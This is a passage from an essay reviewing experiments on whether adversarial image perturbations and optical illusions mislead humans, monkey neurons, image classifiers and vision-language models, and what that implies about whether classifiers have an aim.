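The 38 people in the experiment sorted pictures into two categories, which were cats and dogs in some sessions, spiders and snakes in others, and broccoli and cabbages in the rest. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Ten high-contrast random patterns followed to mask it, each lasting 20 milliseconds, and the person pressed one of two buttons.

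The brief viewing had two purposes. People make mistakes at this speed even on unaltered pictures, so a slight bias toward one answer shows up in their accuracy. With more time they would score close to 100%, and the bias might not be detectable. Brief viewing also leaves little time for signals to travel back from later stages of the visual system to earlier ones. Without that feedback, the brain probably works more like a classifier that computes its answer in a single pass.

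A fall in people's accuracy would prove little by itself, since any interference on a picture makes it harder to recognise. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also showed each kind of picture with its perturbation turned upside down. The flipped perturbation has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the picture. The adversarial pictures fooled two networks not used to build the attack between 57% and 89% of the time, depending on the category and condition, while the flipped perturbations changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. If people also did worse with the original perturbation than with the flipped one, a general loss of picture quality would not explain the difference.

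Another possible explanation is that the upright perturbation happens to cover the parts of the cat that people need to see. The experimenters therefore included a condition in which neither answer was right. For example, a person who had to answer "cat" or "dog" might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", with a slightly larger perturbation of size 40. Hiding parts of an aeroplane gives nobody a reason to prefer "dog" to "cat", so if people choose "dog" more than half the time, the perturbation itself must look somewhat dog-like to them.

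In all three groups of pictures, people chose the targeted label more than half the time, and the bias was strongest for spiders and snakes. It was statistically significant among quick answers but not among the slowest third. When the right answer was available, most people were less accurate on adversarial pictures than on clean ones: 29 of 35 with cats and dogs, 19 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 21 of 32 with vegetables. Most were also less accurate on adversarial pictures than on pictures with flipped perturbations (22 of 35, 16 of 24 and 23 of 32, respectively). Many people took part in more than one group. Averaged over all trials, the difference between adversarial and flipped perturbations was very unlikely to be due to chance for cats and dogs and for vegetables, but it was borderline for spiders and snakes.

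*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports how often the perturbation changed an answer, which counting people does not show. The data are probably the same as in the earlier study, since all the earlier authors are also on this paper and the number of people matches in every group. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on adversarial pictures than on pictures with flipped perturbations. That is one extra mistake in every 11 to 25 pictures, from a perturbation that made unfamiliar networks fail more than half the time.

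### Were these people really fooled?

A perturbation of strength 32 might change what a picture shows. If enough dog-like texture turned a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, "dog" would be the right answer. Elsayed and colleagues reply that people with unlimited time generally still gave the original label, so people who chose a different one after a brief look were wrong. Their evidence was informal. They invited readers to look at the pictures, and asked 13 participants by email about a picture of a spider that people in the experiment had often taken for a snake.

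Veerabadran and colleagues later tested this properly on 50 new people, who could look at the cats and dogs for as long as they liked. They mislabelled 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of those with flipped perturbations. So people with unlimited time were mostly right, as Elsayed and colleagues had claimed. However, the 4.6-point gap is within the range found under brief viewing, which suggests that extra time reduced the effect less than one might expect. Veerabadran and colleagues concede that some of the original result may be due to the perturbation hiding useful parts of the picture, but this could not explain why people called an aeroplane a dog rather than a cat.

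If extra time does protect people, the reason is uncertain. Feedback within the visual system may make them more robust. Or other adversarial images may still fool people who have unlimited time, but nobody can find those images by attacking networks that lack such feedback. Elsayed and colleagues raise both possibilities, and their experiment could not distinguish between them.

### Faint perturbations and unlimited time

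Most attacks on classifiers use much smaller perturbations. Nobody would call a photograph of an omelette a cat after a perturbation of size 2, so asking people what they see would reveal nothing. Veerabadran and colleagues instead showed people two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like a cat. Both copies plainly showed an omelette, so the visible content gave people no reason to pick either one.

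Three online experiments of this kind each tested about 390 people, using perturbation sizes of 2, 4, 8 and 16. In one, both copies showed the animal in question. Networks gave one copy a higher "cat" score than the original and the other a lower score, and people tended to pick the copy with the higher score. A sceptic could say that the perturbation merely sharpened one picture and blurred the other.

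The next experiment compared a copy perturbed towards a wrong label with a copy carrying the mirror image of the same perturbation. The two perturbations were equally strong, but one might still have been more visible. People saw the adversarial copies as more distorted, though a further check indicated that they were not choosing on that basis.

In the last of the three, the experimenters perturbed one copy towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck". They asked people about the same pair twice, once which copy was more cat-like and once which was more truck-like. Someone who always picked the sharper or the more distorted picture would give the same answer both times. People's answers changed with the question, in the direction the networks predicted. The design's weakness is that the question is nearly meaningless, and people may have interpreted it in different ways.

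Averaged over the four perturbation sizes, people picked the copy that the networks favoured about 54% of the time in the first of these experiments and 56% in the other two. The bias grew with the size of the perturbation, but it was detectable even at a size of 2. At that size, people in the cat-or-truck experiment picked the favoured copy on 52% of trials, while a network that had not helped to build the perturbations picked it on 85.3%. The perturbation therefore moved the network's choices about 18 times as far as people's from the 50% expected by guessing. Some of that gap probably reflects inattention, since a person who isn't looking will pick the favoured copy half the time.

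The side-by-side experiments show that a faint perturbation can sway people's choices when they have no other basis for choosing. An effect of two trials in a hundred is hard to notice in oneself, and it doesn't mean that people mistake an omelette for a cat. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single pictures to label, the participants made few mistakes even with perturbations of size 16.

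The effect does not seem to depend on the network resembling the brain. In another experiment, people compared perturbations from a convolutional network, a design partly inspired by the visual cortex, with perturbations from a vision transformer, which lacks that inspiration. They more often chose the transformer's pictures as the better match for the wrong label. Its perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects, and people's preferences rose slightly with the strength of those edges. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks both respond to subtle regularities in natural images, and that similar wiring is not the main reason they do.

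### Attacking the visual cortex of a monkey

An attacker could do better with direct access to the visual system. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) came closer to this in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, where each electrode picked up the firing of nearby neurons. This area is the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects, and the researchers compare it to the layer just before a classifier's label scores.

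They limited the perturbation in a different way from ε. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, they squared every change, added up the squares and took the square root:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}$$

This total is the L2 norm of the perturbation. An attacker with a fixed L2 budget can make a large change in one place by making smaller changes elsewhere. Turning a single pixel from black to white uses $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, of the budget. If the attacker spreads the budget evenly over a picture's 150,528 values, a budget of 1 changes each value by about 0.66 levels out of 255, and a budget of 30 changes each by about 20.

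Guo and colleagues began with an adversarially trained network and fitted it to the recordings, so that it predicted how strongly each site would fire. They used the fitted network to compute perturbations that should raise or lower the firing of each site. They then showed the monkey the clean and altered pictures for 100 milliseconds each, refitted the network to the new recordings, and repeated the cycle over six days. For each site $i$ they calculated a sensitivity at budget $b$:

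$$\tilde{s}_i(b) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i} \times \text{average over pictures } x \text{ of} \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le b} \big|r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)\big|$$

Here $r_i$ is the site's response and $\sigma_i$ is how much that response normally varies between clean pictures. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ lets us compare neurons, whose responses are measured in spikes per second, with network units, whose outputs have no natural scale.

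The monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary network, which fits the common belief that primate vision is more robust. But they were slightly more sensitive than the units of two adversarially trained networks, even though Guo and colleagues could attack the networks through their exact weights and had only an imperfect model of the monkey's neurons. As that model improved between the second and sixth days, the measured effect at a budget of 1 grew 2.7-fold. The neurons' true sensitivity is therefore at least as high as measured, and perhaps a good deal higher.

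Each site fires strongly for some kinds of picture and weakly for others. On average, a budget of slightly over 2.5 was enough to make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as it normally did to one from its most preferred. At a budget of 10, the altered pictures drove the sites to about 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for clean pictures from their most preferred categories. Most of these altered pictures did not look like members of the preferred category.

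At a budget of 1, people could hardly see the perturbations. Guo and colleagues showed 50 people two pictures in quick succession and asked whether they were identical. People were right 51% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were right 97.4% of the time on occasional trials with two quite different pictures, so they were paying attention.

Guo and colleagues measured neurons, not the monkey's choices, so their results don't show that the monkey misidentified anything. Its brain might correct the errors of a few neurons by pooling signals from many. They mention this explanation, as well as the possibility that primates' object recognition is less robust than it seems.

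### Perturbations that change what people report

Two members of the same team tested that second possibility on people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) suspected that earlier experimenters had used the wrong networks to design images meant to fool people. Elsayed and colleagues had designed their perturbations mainly to fool ordinary networks. If adversarially trained networks have sensitivities more like ours, perturbations that fool them should also be more likely to fool us.

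Gaziv and colleagues altered the same photographs using an ordinary network and versions of it trained adversarially to different degrees. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no mask, and chose the best of nine labels, such as "dog", "frog" or "crab". The L2 budget went up to 30, which is large for research on classifiers but smaller than the L2 norm of 48.7 that Guo and colleagues calculate for the perturbations used by Elsayed and colleagues.

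Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. At a budget of 30, about 90% of the time, perturbations from one of the adversarially trained networks stopped people from giving the original label. When Gaziv and colleagues designed perturbations to make people choose a particular wrong label, people chose it 60% of the time, while guessing would have produced it 11% of the time. Blending in a photograph of the target animal at the same budget had no measurable effect. The attack also worked on photographs from other sources, succeeding 55% of the time on pictures from the internet and social media.

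These effects are far larger than those Elsayed and colleagues found, though the overall change to the picture was smaller. Increasing the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. People were sensitive to the perturbations but still more robust than the networks, needing roughly twice the perturbation to show the same disruption as a second network of the same type.

These people may not have been making mistakes, however. Perturbations from adversarially trained networks resemble real things. A picture of a dog altered towards "bird" may acquire recognisable parts of a bird, and a person who then answers "bird" has perhaps described the new picture correctly. Guo and colleagues had themselves objected to budgets above 20 for this reason, following an argument by Florian Tramèr and colleagues that an attacker with such a budget can fool people by pasting in the target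 object.

The figures that Gaziv and colleagues give let us check how much pasting a budget of 30 allows. Two typical photographs lie about 130 apart by the same measure. Replacing a fraction $f$ of one with the corresponding part of the other costs about $130\sqrt{f}$, so a budget of 30 pays for

$$f = \left(\frac{30}{130}\right)^2 \approx 0.05,$$

or a square about 52 pixels wide in a picture of 224 by 224. That is room for a small but perfectly recognisable frog.

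Pasting would leave most of the original dog in view, though, and people would probably still report a dog much of the time. The changes made using adversarially trained networks also removed the impression of the original animal, which is harder. So the result shows that people's reports can change completely within a distance that most researchers had thought safe. Whether the changed reports are errors depends on whether the altered picture still shows a dog, and the experiment offers no independent way to decide that. Judgments from people with unlimited viewing time might have provided one, but the longest viewing time was 800 milliseconds.

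### How far does the resemblance go?

Findings since 2025 are mixed on how closely adversarially trained networks resemble primate vision. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) extends Guo and colleagues' approach from single sites to populations of neurons. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) reports in its title the same contrast between the two kinds of network that Gaziv and colleagues found in people. Reznik and colleagues cite experiments from 2026 in which adversarially trained networks gave stronger control over neurons than ordinary ones did.

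*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports a less favourable result from a different measurement, which compares, picture by picture, how strongly the internal activity of two systems favours one category over another. Nine adversarially trained networks were no closer to a macaque's visual cortex than ordinary networks were, and if anything slightly further away, with a correlation of 0.27. They correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.69. Adversarial training seems to have moved them towards a common solution that differs from the monkey's.

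These findings can both be right. The perturbation experiments test which small changes to a given photograph have a large effect, while the correlation is based on responses across different photographs. A network could be sensitive to some of the same small changes as people are and still sort pictures rather differently.

The experiment by Reznik and colleagues supports that view for people. Its 60 participants chose between two labels for each picture, with no time limit, and adversarially trained classifiers predicted their choices no better than a coin flip. The majority view of the other participants predicted an individual's choice about 86% of the time, so the choices were far from random. Even on pictures that all ten viewers labeled the same way, the classifiers' agreement with the viewers ranged from 45.3% to 54.5%.

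That comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers, because the experimenters searched for pictures that would fool them but did no such search for any of the people. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that each person's visual system may have weaknesses of its own. Such weaknesses would be hard to find, since nobody can test thousands of perturbations on one person as they can on a classifier.

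To avoid this problem, Reznik and colleagues tested 17 more classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures, so neither the classifiers nor the people had been targets. These classifiers agreed with individual people on 67.3% of choices on average, while two people agreed with each other on 81.3%. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more often.

### Guessing what the machine said

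Other researchers have asked people to predict a classifier's mistake instead of trying to fool them. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 48 fooling images to 200 people. One was a golden blob that a network had labelled "bagel". The researchers told people that a machine had labelled each image and asked them to choose the machine's label from two options. The other option was the label of another image in the set, picked at random. People chose the machine's label 74% of the time.

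The result held up in harder versions of the experiment. People tended to prefer the network's top-ranked label even to its second-ranked one, which for the blob was "pretzel". When people could choose from all 48 labels, 88% of them picked the machine's label more often than chance would predict. Zhou and Firestone also showed people handwritten digits that an attacker had altered, and asked which wrong digit the machine had given as its answer. In another experiment, the attacker had altered only a corner of each photograph, about 2% of its pixels. The preprint, *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), reports that 87% of people still beat chance at guessing the machine's label.

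Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) pointed out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that these percentages make the agreement look stronger than it is. A person choosing at random from 48 labels for each of 48 images would match the machine about once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. The chance of getting at least two matches at random is about 26%, and the chance of getting exactly one is 37%, so the method would count about 45% of people who guessed at random as agreeing.

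Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement instead. With 48 labels, it was 10.1%, compared with 2.1% for guessing. None of the 335 people in the two versions of that experiment agreed with the classifier on as many as half the images. For the altered digits, average agreement was 16%, compared with 11.1% for guessing. A few images accounted for much of the agreement, including one labelled "chainlink fence" that looked like a chainlink fence.

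Dujmović and colleagues' own experiments suggest that people were agreeing with the network by picking whichever available label fit the image best. One fooling image contained a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labelled it "volcano" with over 99% confidence. Given random alternatives, a person can work out that "volcano" fits the colour best. The researchers instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which suit an orange glow about as well. Across ten such images, average agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with competing ones, when guessing would give 25%. The network had chosen from all 1,000 labels, so it was evidently responding to something more specific than people could find.

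Agreement also depended on which image the experimenters chose. For the same ten labels, people agreed with the network much more often than chance on the most convincing fooling images and less often than chance on the least convincing, although the network was about equally confident in both. When Dujmović and colleagues generated new images resembling television static, agreement was at chance for every image.

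The two teams agree that people match machines more often than chance on many of these images. Zhou and Firestone took this as evidence that people and machines classify images in related ways. That seems too strong after the experiments with competing labels, since a rough sense of colour and shape explains most of the agreement. But Dujmović and colleagues chose the competing labels they thought would be hardest to rule out, so the near-chance result should not be taken as typical of fooling images in general.

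Whichever team is right, people can guess a machine's label without being misled by the picture themselves. A teacher can see that a pupil has read a badly written 4 as a 9 without misreading it herself, and the people who guessed how a machine had misread a digit were in the same position. Zhou and Firestone did run one version that simply asked "What is this?", and the results hardly changed. But that version used fooling images, which have no right answer for people to be led away from.

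An experiment shows that a picture misleads people only if they give a wrong answer when the right one is available. Elsayed and colleagues' experiment with pictures of cats and dogs met this condition, as did the follow-up with unlimited time. Gaziv and colleagues' experiment also met it if their altered pictures still showed the original animals. The aeroplane trials and the side-by-side comparisons had no right answer, so they measure only how far a perturbation can sway a choice.

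The table covers the experiments with perturbed photographs. Perturbation sizes are on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values. For L2 budgets, the figure in brackets is the change to each value if the attacker spreads the budget evenly.

| Study | Viewing time | Perturbation size | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 63 or 71 ms, then a mask | 32 | Error rate 4 to 9 points higher than with flipped perturbations |
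| Elsayed and colleagues, no right answer | 63 or 71 ms, then a mask | 40 | People chose the targeted label more than half the time |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, cats and dogs | Unlimited | 32 | 13.5% errors, against 8.9% with flipped perturbations |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, cat-or-truck design | Unlimited | 2 | People picked the predicted copy 52% of the time, a network 85.3% |
| Guo and colleagues, monkey cortex | 100 ms | L2 of about 2.5 (1.6) | Sites responded to their least favoured category as to their favourite |
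| Gaziv and colleagues | 200 ms, no mask | L2 of 30 (20) | About 90% of answers left the original label; 60% reached a chosen target |

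## Are optical illusions the same kind of failure?

The adversarial pictures in most of those experiments misled people only some of the time. Optical illusions mislead almost everyone, even when people can look for as long as they like. If illusions are the same kind of failure as adversarial examples, they are clearer evidence than those experiments are that a system with an aim can fail in this way.

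### Three illusions

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, which dates from 1889, two lines have the same length. One ends in arrowheads, whose fins fold back over the line, and the other ends in fins that spread outwards. The line with the outward fins looks longer.

Edward Adelson's checker shadow illusion shows a cylinder casting a shadow across a checkerboard. A dark square outside the shadow and a light square inside it are the same shade of grey on the page, but viewers see the square in the shadow as clearly lighter.

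In the third illusion, a thin, tilted rhombus slides horizontally across a screen. If it stands out strongly from the background, people see it move horizontally, but if it is faint, they see it move diagonally. A fat rhombus seems to move horizontally in both cases. Such errors can be large. People watching certain faint patterns made of two overlapping sets of moving stripes misjudged the direction of movement by about 55 degrees.

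### Why a working visual system would produce illusions

Many vision scientists regard illusions as by-products of a system that is working properly. On the website of the Perceptual Science Group @ MIT, Adelson explains the checker-shadow illusion by saying that vision has to work out the colour of surfaces, and the amount of light reaching the eye is a poor guide to that. Suppose the light squares of a checked floor reflect 60% of the light and the dark squares 20%, and a shadow cuts the light to a third. A light square in the shadow then sends the eye as much light as a dark square outside it. Someone who wants to know how the floor is painted should still call the first square lighter. The Illusions Index's *Adelson's Checker-Shadow Illusion* points out that in a real room they would be right.

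According to Adelson, the visual system compensates for shadows by using cues that are usually reliable. It compares each square with its neighbours, and it largely ignores gradual changes in brightness, because shadows tend to have softer edges than paint.

Shapiro (2018) objects that simple computations on the image can easily explain the checker shadow without supposing that the viewer infers anything about shadows. That may be right about the mechanism, but a filter that discards gradual changes in brightness would also discard many shadows, so it could be how vision recovers the colour of surfaces. A simple mechanism can still serve an aim, as a torpedo's steering does.

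### A best estimate that is predictably wrong

Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) give a more exact explanation of the moving rhombus in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*. They treat seeing movement as a statistical problem and work out which errors the best solution would make.

The problem arises because a single edge gives ambiguous information about its motion. If we watch a long straight edge through a small hole, we can see how fast it moves at right angles to itself, but not whether it is also sliding along its own length, so many velocities fit what we see. A different set of velocities fits a second edge at a different angle, and with perfect measurements only the true velocity would fit both.

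Weiss and colleagues assume that the measurements are noisy and that slow movements are more common than fast ones. Bayes' rule combines the two assumptions:

$$P(v \mid \text{image}) \;\propto\; e^{-\lVert v\rVert^2/2\sigma_p^2} \;\prod_i P(\text{image at } i \mid v)$$

The first factor represents how common the velocity $v$ is, and it shrinks as the speed grows, at a rate set by $\sigma_p$. The remaining factors represent how well $v$ fits the measurements at each place $i$ in the image, allowing for noise of size $\sigma$. The model's estimate is the velocity with the highest resulting probability.

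Estimating this way reduces error on average. If the noise in a measured speed is as large as the usual spread of real speeds, halving every measurement halves the average squared error. But the estimate is then, on average, half the true speed, an error that is small for slow objects and large for fast ones.

For a rhombus, the model multiplies the velocity along each of its two axes by $S/(S+k)$, where $S$ is the sum of the squared brightness changes along that axis and $k$ is $\sigma^2/\sigma_p^2$. The sides of a thin rhombus run nearly parallel to its long axis, so brightness hardly changes in that direction and $S$ is small. If the rhombus is also faint, $S$ is so small that the model estimates almost no movement along the long axis.

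The table shows the result for a rhombus that moves horizontally with its long axis tilted at 45 degrees. The numbers are invented, and $k = 1$. The sides of the thin rhombus meet at 10 degrees and those of the fat one at 80 degrees. The faint versions have a tenth of the contrast, which divides $S$ by 100.

| Rhombus | $S$ along short axis | $S$ along long axis | Multipliers | Error in direction |
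|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin, strong contrast | 992 | 7.6 | 0.999 and 0.88 | 3.5° |
| Thin, faint | 9.92 | 0.076 | 0.91 and 0.07 | 41° |
| Fat, faint | 5.87 | 4.13 | 0.85 and 0.81 | 1.7° |

People make the same pattern of errors. Weiss and colleagues showed three people faint rhombuses, from thin to fat, and asked them to indicate which way each one was moving. The model fitted their answers closely. It has one adjustable number, the ratio of $\sigma$ to $\sigma_p$, and no value of that ratio would make thin rhombuses easier to judge than fat ones, or faint ones easier than strong ones.

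The same model reproduced the general pattern of several other experiments, including the finding that faint stripes seem to move more slowly than strong ones. This may be why drivers speed up in fog. However, Weiss and colleagues set the adjustable number by hand for each experiment, and the model did not exactly match how perceived speed falls with contrast until they added a correction. They also had no direct evidence that slow movements are more common, though they thought measuring movement in the world could test this.

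These errors are evidence that human vision estimates velocity. If we suppose that it does and make the two assumptions, we can predict which shapes people will misjudge and in which direction. A system that had nothing to do with velocity would be unlikely to make these particular mistakes. A collection of rules, such as averaging the movements of the edges when a shape is thin and faint, could also fit the results, but as Weiss and colleagues point out, a complicated enough collection would fit any results.

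So a systematic error can be evidence for an objective, but only together with the assumptions. A system that treated all speeds as equally common, but for which overestimating speed was worse than underestimating it, would also give low estimates when the image was faint.

### Seeing one thing and knowing another

The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal after a viewer measures them and finds them equal. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, says illusions are informative about perception rather than judgement because they persist in this way. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that perception is largely unaffected by belief. On their view, the process that makes one line look longer has no access to what the viewer learned by measuring.

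The viewer herself has access to it. If she has to cut two shelves to the length of those lines, she will cut them to equal lengths. Her use of the ruler shows that she aims to get the length right, even though part of her visual system keeps producing the wrong answer.

Some researchers believe that people can act correctly even without a ruler, because the brain uses separate visual pathways for perceiving objects and for handling them. The main evidence comes from the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a disc looks smaller among large circles than among small ones. In 1995 Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Melvyn Goodale asked people to pick up discs from such displays and measured how far they opened their finger and thumb as they reached. The illusion determined which disc people chose, but their grip mostly matched the disc's real size. Other researchers doubt that this shows a pathway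 unaffected by the illusion. *How prism adaptation reveals the distinct use of size and positions* notes that in the 1995 data the illusion changed people's grip about 65% as much as it changed their judgments.

Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016), in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*, repeated the test with 144 people in four laboratories. They showed one disc at a time because people grasp only one, and comparing two discs directly makes the illusion about 50% stronger. They also corrected for differences in how steeply each measure responds to a real change in size. The illusion then affected grip about as much as perceived size. The grips did not vary with the gaps between disc and circles as they would if people were merely steering their fingers around the circles, which is the explanation Goodale's side had suggested.

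Whitwell, Garach and colleagues, including Goodale, replied in defence of the original view in *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion* (2023). In their experiment with 24 people, a disc among large circles had to be 2.6 mm wider on average to look the same size as a 30 mm disc among small ones, an error of about 9%. People's grips nevertheless followed the real sizes. Eye tracking gave no sign that they ignored the surrounding circles more when grasping than when estimating size.

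Kopiske and colleagues' result seems more reliable for the Ebbinghaus illusion, since they tested six times as many people and had reviewers approve the plan before they collected data. It may not hold for other illusions. In *Why some size illusions affect grip aperture* (2020), Smeets, Kleijn and colleagues found one that changed judgments of size by about 10% without affecting grasping. They suggest that the Ebbinghaus illusion is unusual because it also changes where things seem to be.

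Either way, a grip that is slightly too wide or too narrow doesn't stop anyone from picking up a disc. The hand opens wider than it needs to and closes until it touches something. In Kopiske and colleagues' experiment, goggles blocked people's view just after the hand began to move, so they had to correct any remaining error by touch.

### How illusions differ from adversarial examples

People discover illusions by noticing them or by drawing figures to test an idea about vision, whereas attackers usually compute adversarial examples from a classifier's gradient. The methods differ mainly because nobody can compute a gradient for a person.

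The size of the change differs too. The fins on the Müller-Lyer lines are easy to see, and erasing them would change some pixels by up to 255 brightness levels, whereas a change of about one level per pixel was enough to make the classifier mislabel the panda. But as with the dog and the whistle, how easily people can see a change is a poor guide to its effect on another system.

A more important difference is how far anyone can control the error. Outward fins make a line look longer and inward fins make it look shorter, but no arrangement of fins makes it look like an unrelated object of the experimenter's choice. An attacker can usually make an undefended classifier return whichever label they like. The altered photographs that led people to choose a particular wrong animal come closer to this than any classical illusion does, though those answers may not have been mistakes.

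The two kinds of error also have different explanations. In the rhombus illusion, the direction of people's error follows from assumptions about what is common in the world. The linear account of adversarial examples explains why a faint pattern can change the label, but not why that pattern should indicate a gibbon. If the pattern does tend to occur in photographs of gibbons, as the account based on non-robust features suggests, the two kinds of error are more alike. The attack would then exploit a usually reliable cue, much as the checker shadow illusion exploits soft edges.

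### Testing vision-language models on illusions

Researchers can also show illusions to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (2023), four early models mostly did not answer as people do. Later models often do, but they may have learned those answers from the many published descriptions of famous illusions.

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) altered ten well-known illusions so that nothing in them was misleading. In his version of the Müller-Lyer figure, for example, one line really was much longer. The leading models he tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, treated most of the altered pictures as illusions. People don't make that mistake when they look at two plainly unequal lines, so Ullman concludes that the models were probably matching the pictures to similar ones from training.

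Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, tested 15 models on a larger set of illusions. GPT-5 scored 91.72% on the originals, but only 4.45% when the researchers altered the figures so that the opposite answer was right. To score, a model had to answer both a question and its reverse correctly ("same?" and "different?"), so guessing at random would have scored 25%. GPT-5 did much worse because it kept giving the answer that was right for the original illusion. The alterations were sometimes hard to see, but that explains only part of the drop. On matching pictures without the misleading surroundings, altering the figures lowered GPT-5's score less, from 96.55% to 52.24%.

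GPT-5's errors are as systematic as the errors people make with the rhombus, and they too are evidence for an objective. They suggest the objective is to give the usual answer for a familiar figure rather than to compare the lines. When Sun and colleagues told the model to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully, its score on altered size illusions rose by 64 percentage points, while its score on the originals fell by 84. With that instruction, it could evidently detect the differences, but it missed that the original figures were equal. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, did about equally well on both kinds of picture, at 45.52% and 50.66%.

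Watanabe's experiment suggests that memory is not the whole explanation. He made new drawings of 25 illusions, along with reversed versions and controls without the misleading parts, and showed them to two recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. When he told Sonnet the true answer and then asked which side looked longer, lighter or larger, it sometimes replied "same". When it could reason first and named a side, it chose the one people see that way 85% of the time. Its answers tended to switch sides when the misleading parts did, which recognising the figure would not explain. When asked what was physically true, it gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time.

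This resembles a person who has measured the lines and still sees them as unequal. But both models also reported illusions in some of the control pictures, such as a triangle in a figure where people see none. Watanabe acknowledges that he cannot tell from his data whether the models see such figures as people do or may have learned how people describe them.

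## What does the comparison with people prove about classifiers?

When somebody tampers with a picture of a cat and a viewer calls it a dog, we don't conclude that she wasn't trying to name the animal. She was trying, and she got it wrong. A defender of classifiers can ask for the same treatment:

1. **People have the aim:** People who say what is in a picture are generally trying to name it correctly.
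2. **People fail too:** Some adversarial images and optical illusions lead them to a wrong answer.
3. So a system can fail in this way and still have the aim.
4. So a classifier's failing in this way does not show that it lacks the aim.

The comparison is an argument from parity, because it applies one standard to people and classifiers. It requires only that some kind of system has the aim and sometimes fails, and doesn't depend on classifiers seeing as people do.

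### What a counterexample can do

The Go programs had already shown that a system with an aim can lose to an opponent who knows its weaknesses. But those defeats took a whole game, so someone could still hold that a system with an aim must withstand small changes to what is in front of it. In symbols, the claim is

$$\forall x\;\big(\text{Aim}(x) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{Fooled}(x)\big),$$

where "Fooled" means that a small, deliberately chosen change makes the system err. The people who mislabelled perturbed cats and dogs, with as much time as they wanted, had the aim and still erred. If their perturbations count as small, the claim is false.

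Dropping the claim tells us nothing new about any particular classifier, though, because a classifier could be easy to fool whether or not it has the aim. A shopkeeper who accepts a forged coin may still want to be paid, but the fact that a vending machine can be fooled in the same way doesn't suggest that it wants money.

The comparison with people refutes only the claim that no system with an aim is as fragile as a classifier. Someone could still say that systems with aims are seldom that fragile and that people are an exception. To judge this weaker claim, we would have to estimate how likely the fragility is with and without an aim, and one species is a small sample for that.

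### People need larger changes and make fewer mistakes

One objection is that people's and classifiers' failures differ too much to be judged by a single standard. A change of one brightness level made a classifier label the panda a gibbon, whereas a change of 32 levels led people to make a few more errors in a hundred. Veerabadran and colleagues describe the difference as one of balance between two signals in an altered picture, a strong one from the animal and a weak one from the perturbation. Under ordinary viewing, people's answers depend mainly on the strong signal, while networks' answers depend mainly on the weak one.

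A critic of classifiers could therefore say that a system with an aim must withstand any change of up to two levels. No experiment described so far contradicts this, since perturbations that faint only influenced which of two copies of the same photograph people chose. But the only apparent reason to set the limit at two is that people can withstand changes that small, and this assumes the disputed claim that a system more sensitive than people cannot have the aim.

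The measured gap may also exaggerate the real one, because attackers can compute a damaging change for a network but not for a person. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical claim by Ford and colleagues that any classifier, human or machine, will have adversarial examples in a space with many dimensions if it makes some errors on randomly corrupted pictures. The geometry is easy to state. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value in a picture, and a viewer misnames 1% of the noisy copies. Whatever shape the set of misnamed pictures has, at least half of the noisy copies then lie within an L2 distance of

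$$d = -\Phi^{-1}(0.01)\,\sigma \approx 2.33\,\sigma$$

from a picture that the viewer misnames, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a picture with 150,528 values, the noise itself has an L2 norm of about $388\,\sigma$. The further change that would cause an error is therefore some 167 times smaller than the noise already present. For heavy noise, with $\sigma$ at 50 levels, it comes to 0.3 of a level per value.

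This result assumes that the viewer is a fixed function of the pixel values, which people are not. They may answer differently when they see the same picture twice, and random variation in the eye may well swamp a change of a third of a level. The result also concerns pictures that are already noisy. It suggests that people have weaknesses nobody has the means to find, but it doesn't show that they are as fragile as classifiers.

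It also matters little to the parity argument whether the same pictures fool people and networks, because the argument requires only that something fools people. Dujmović and colleagues found that people seldom agreed with the machine's label, even on images to which several networks confidently gave the same one. That is evidence against people and networks sharing features, but it doesn't undermine the parity argument.

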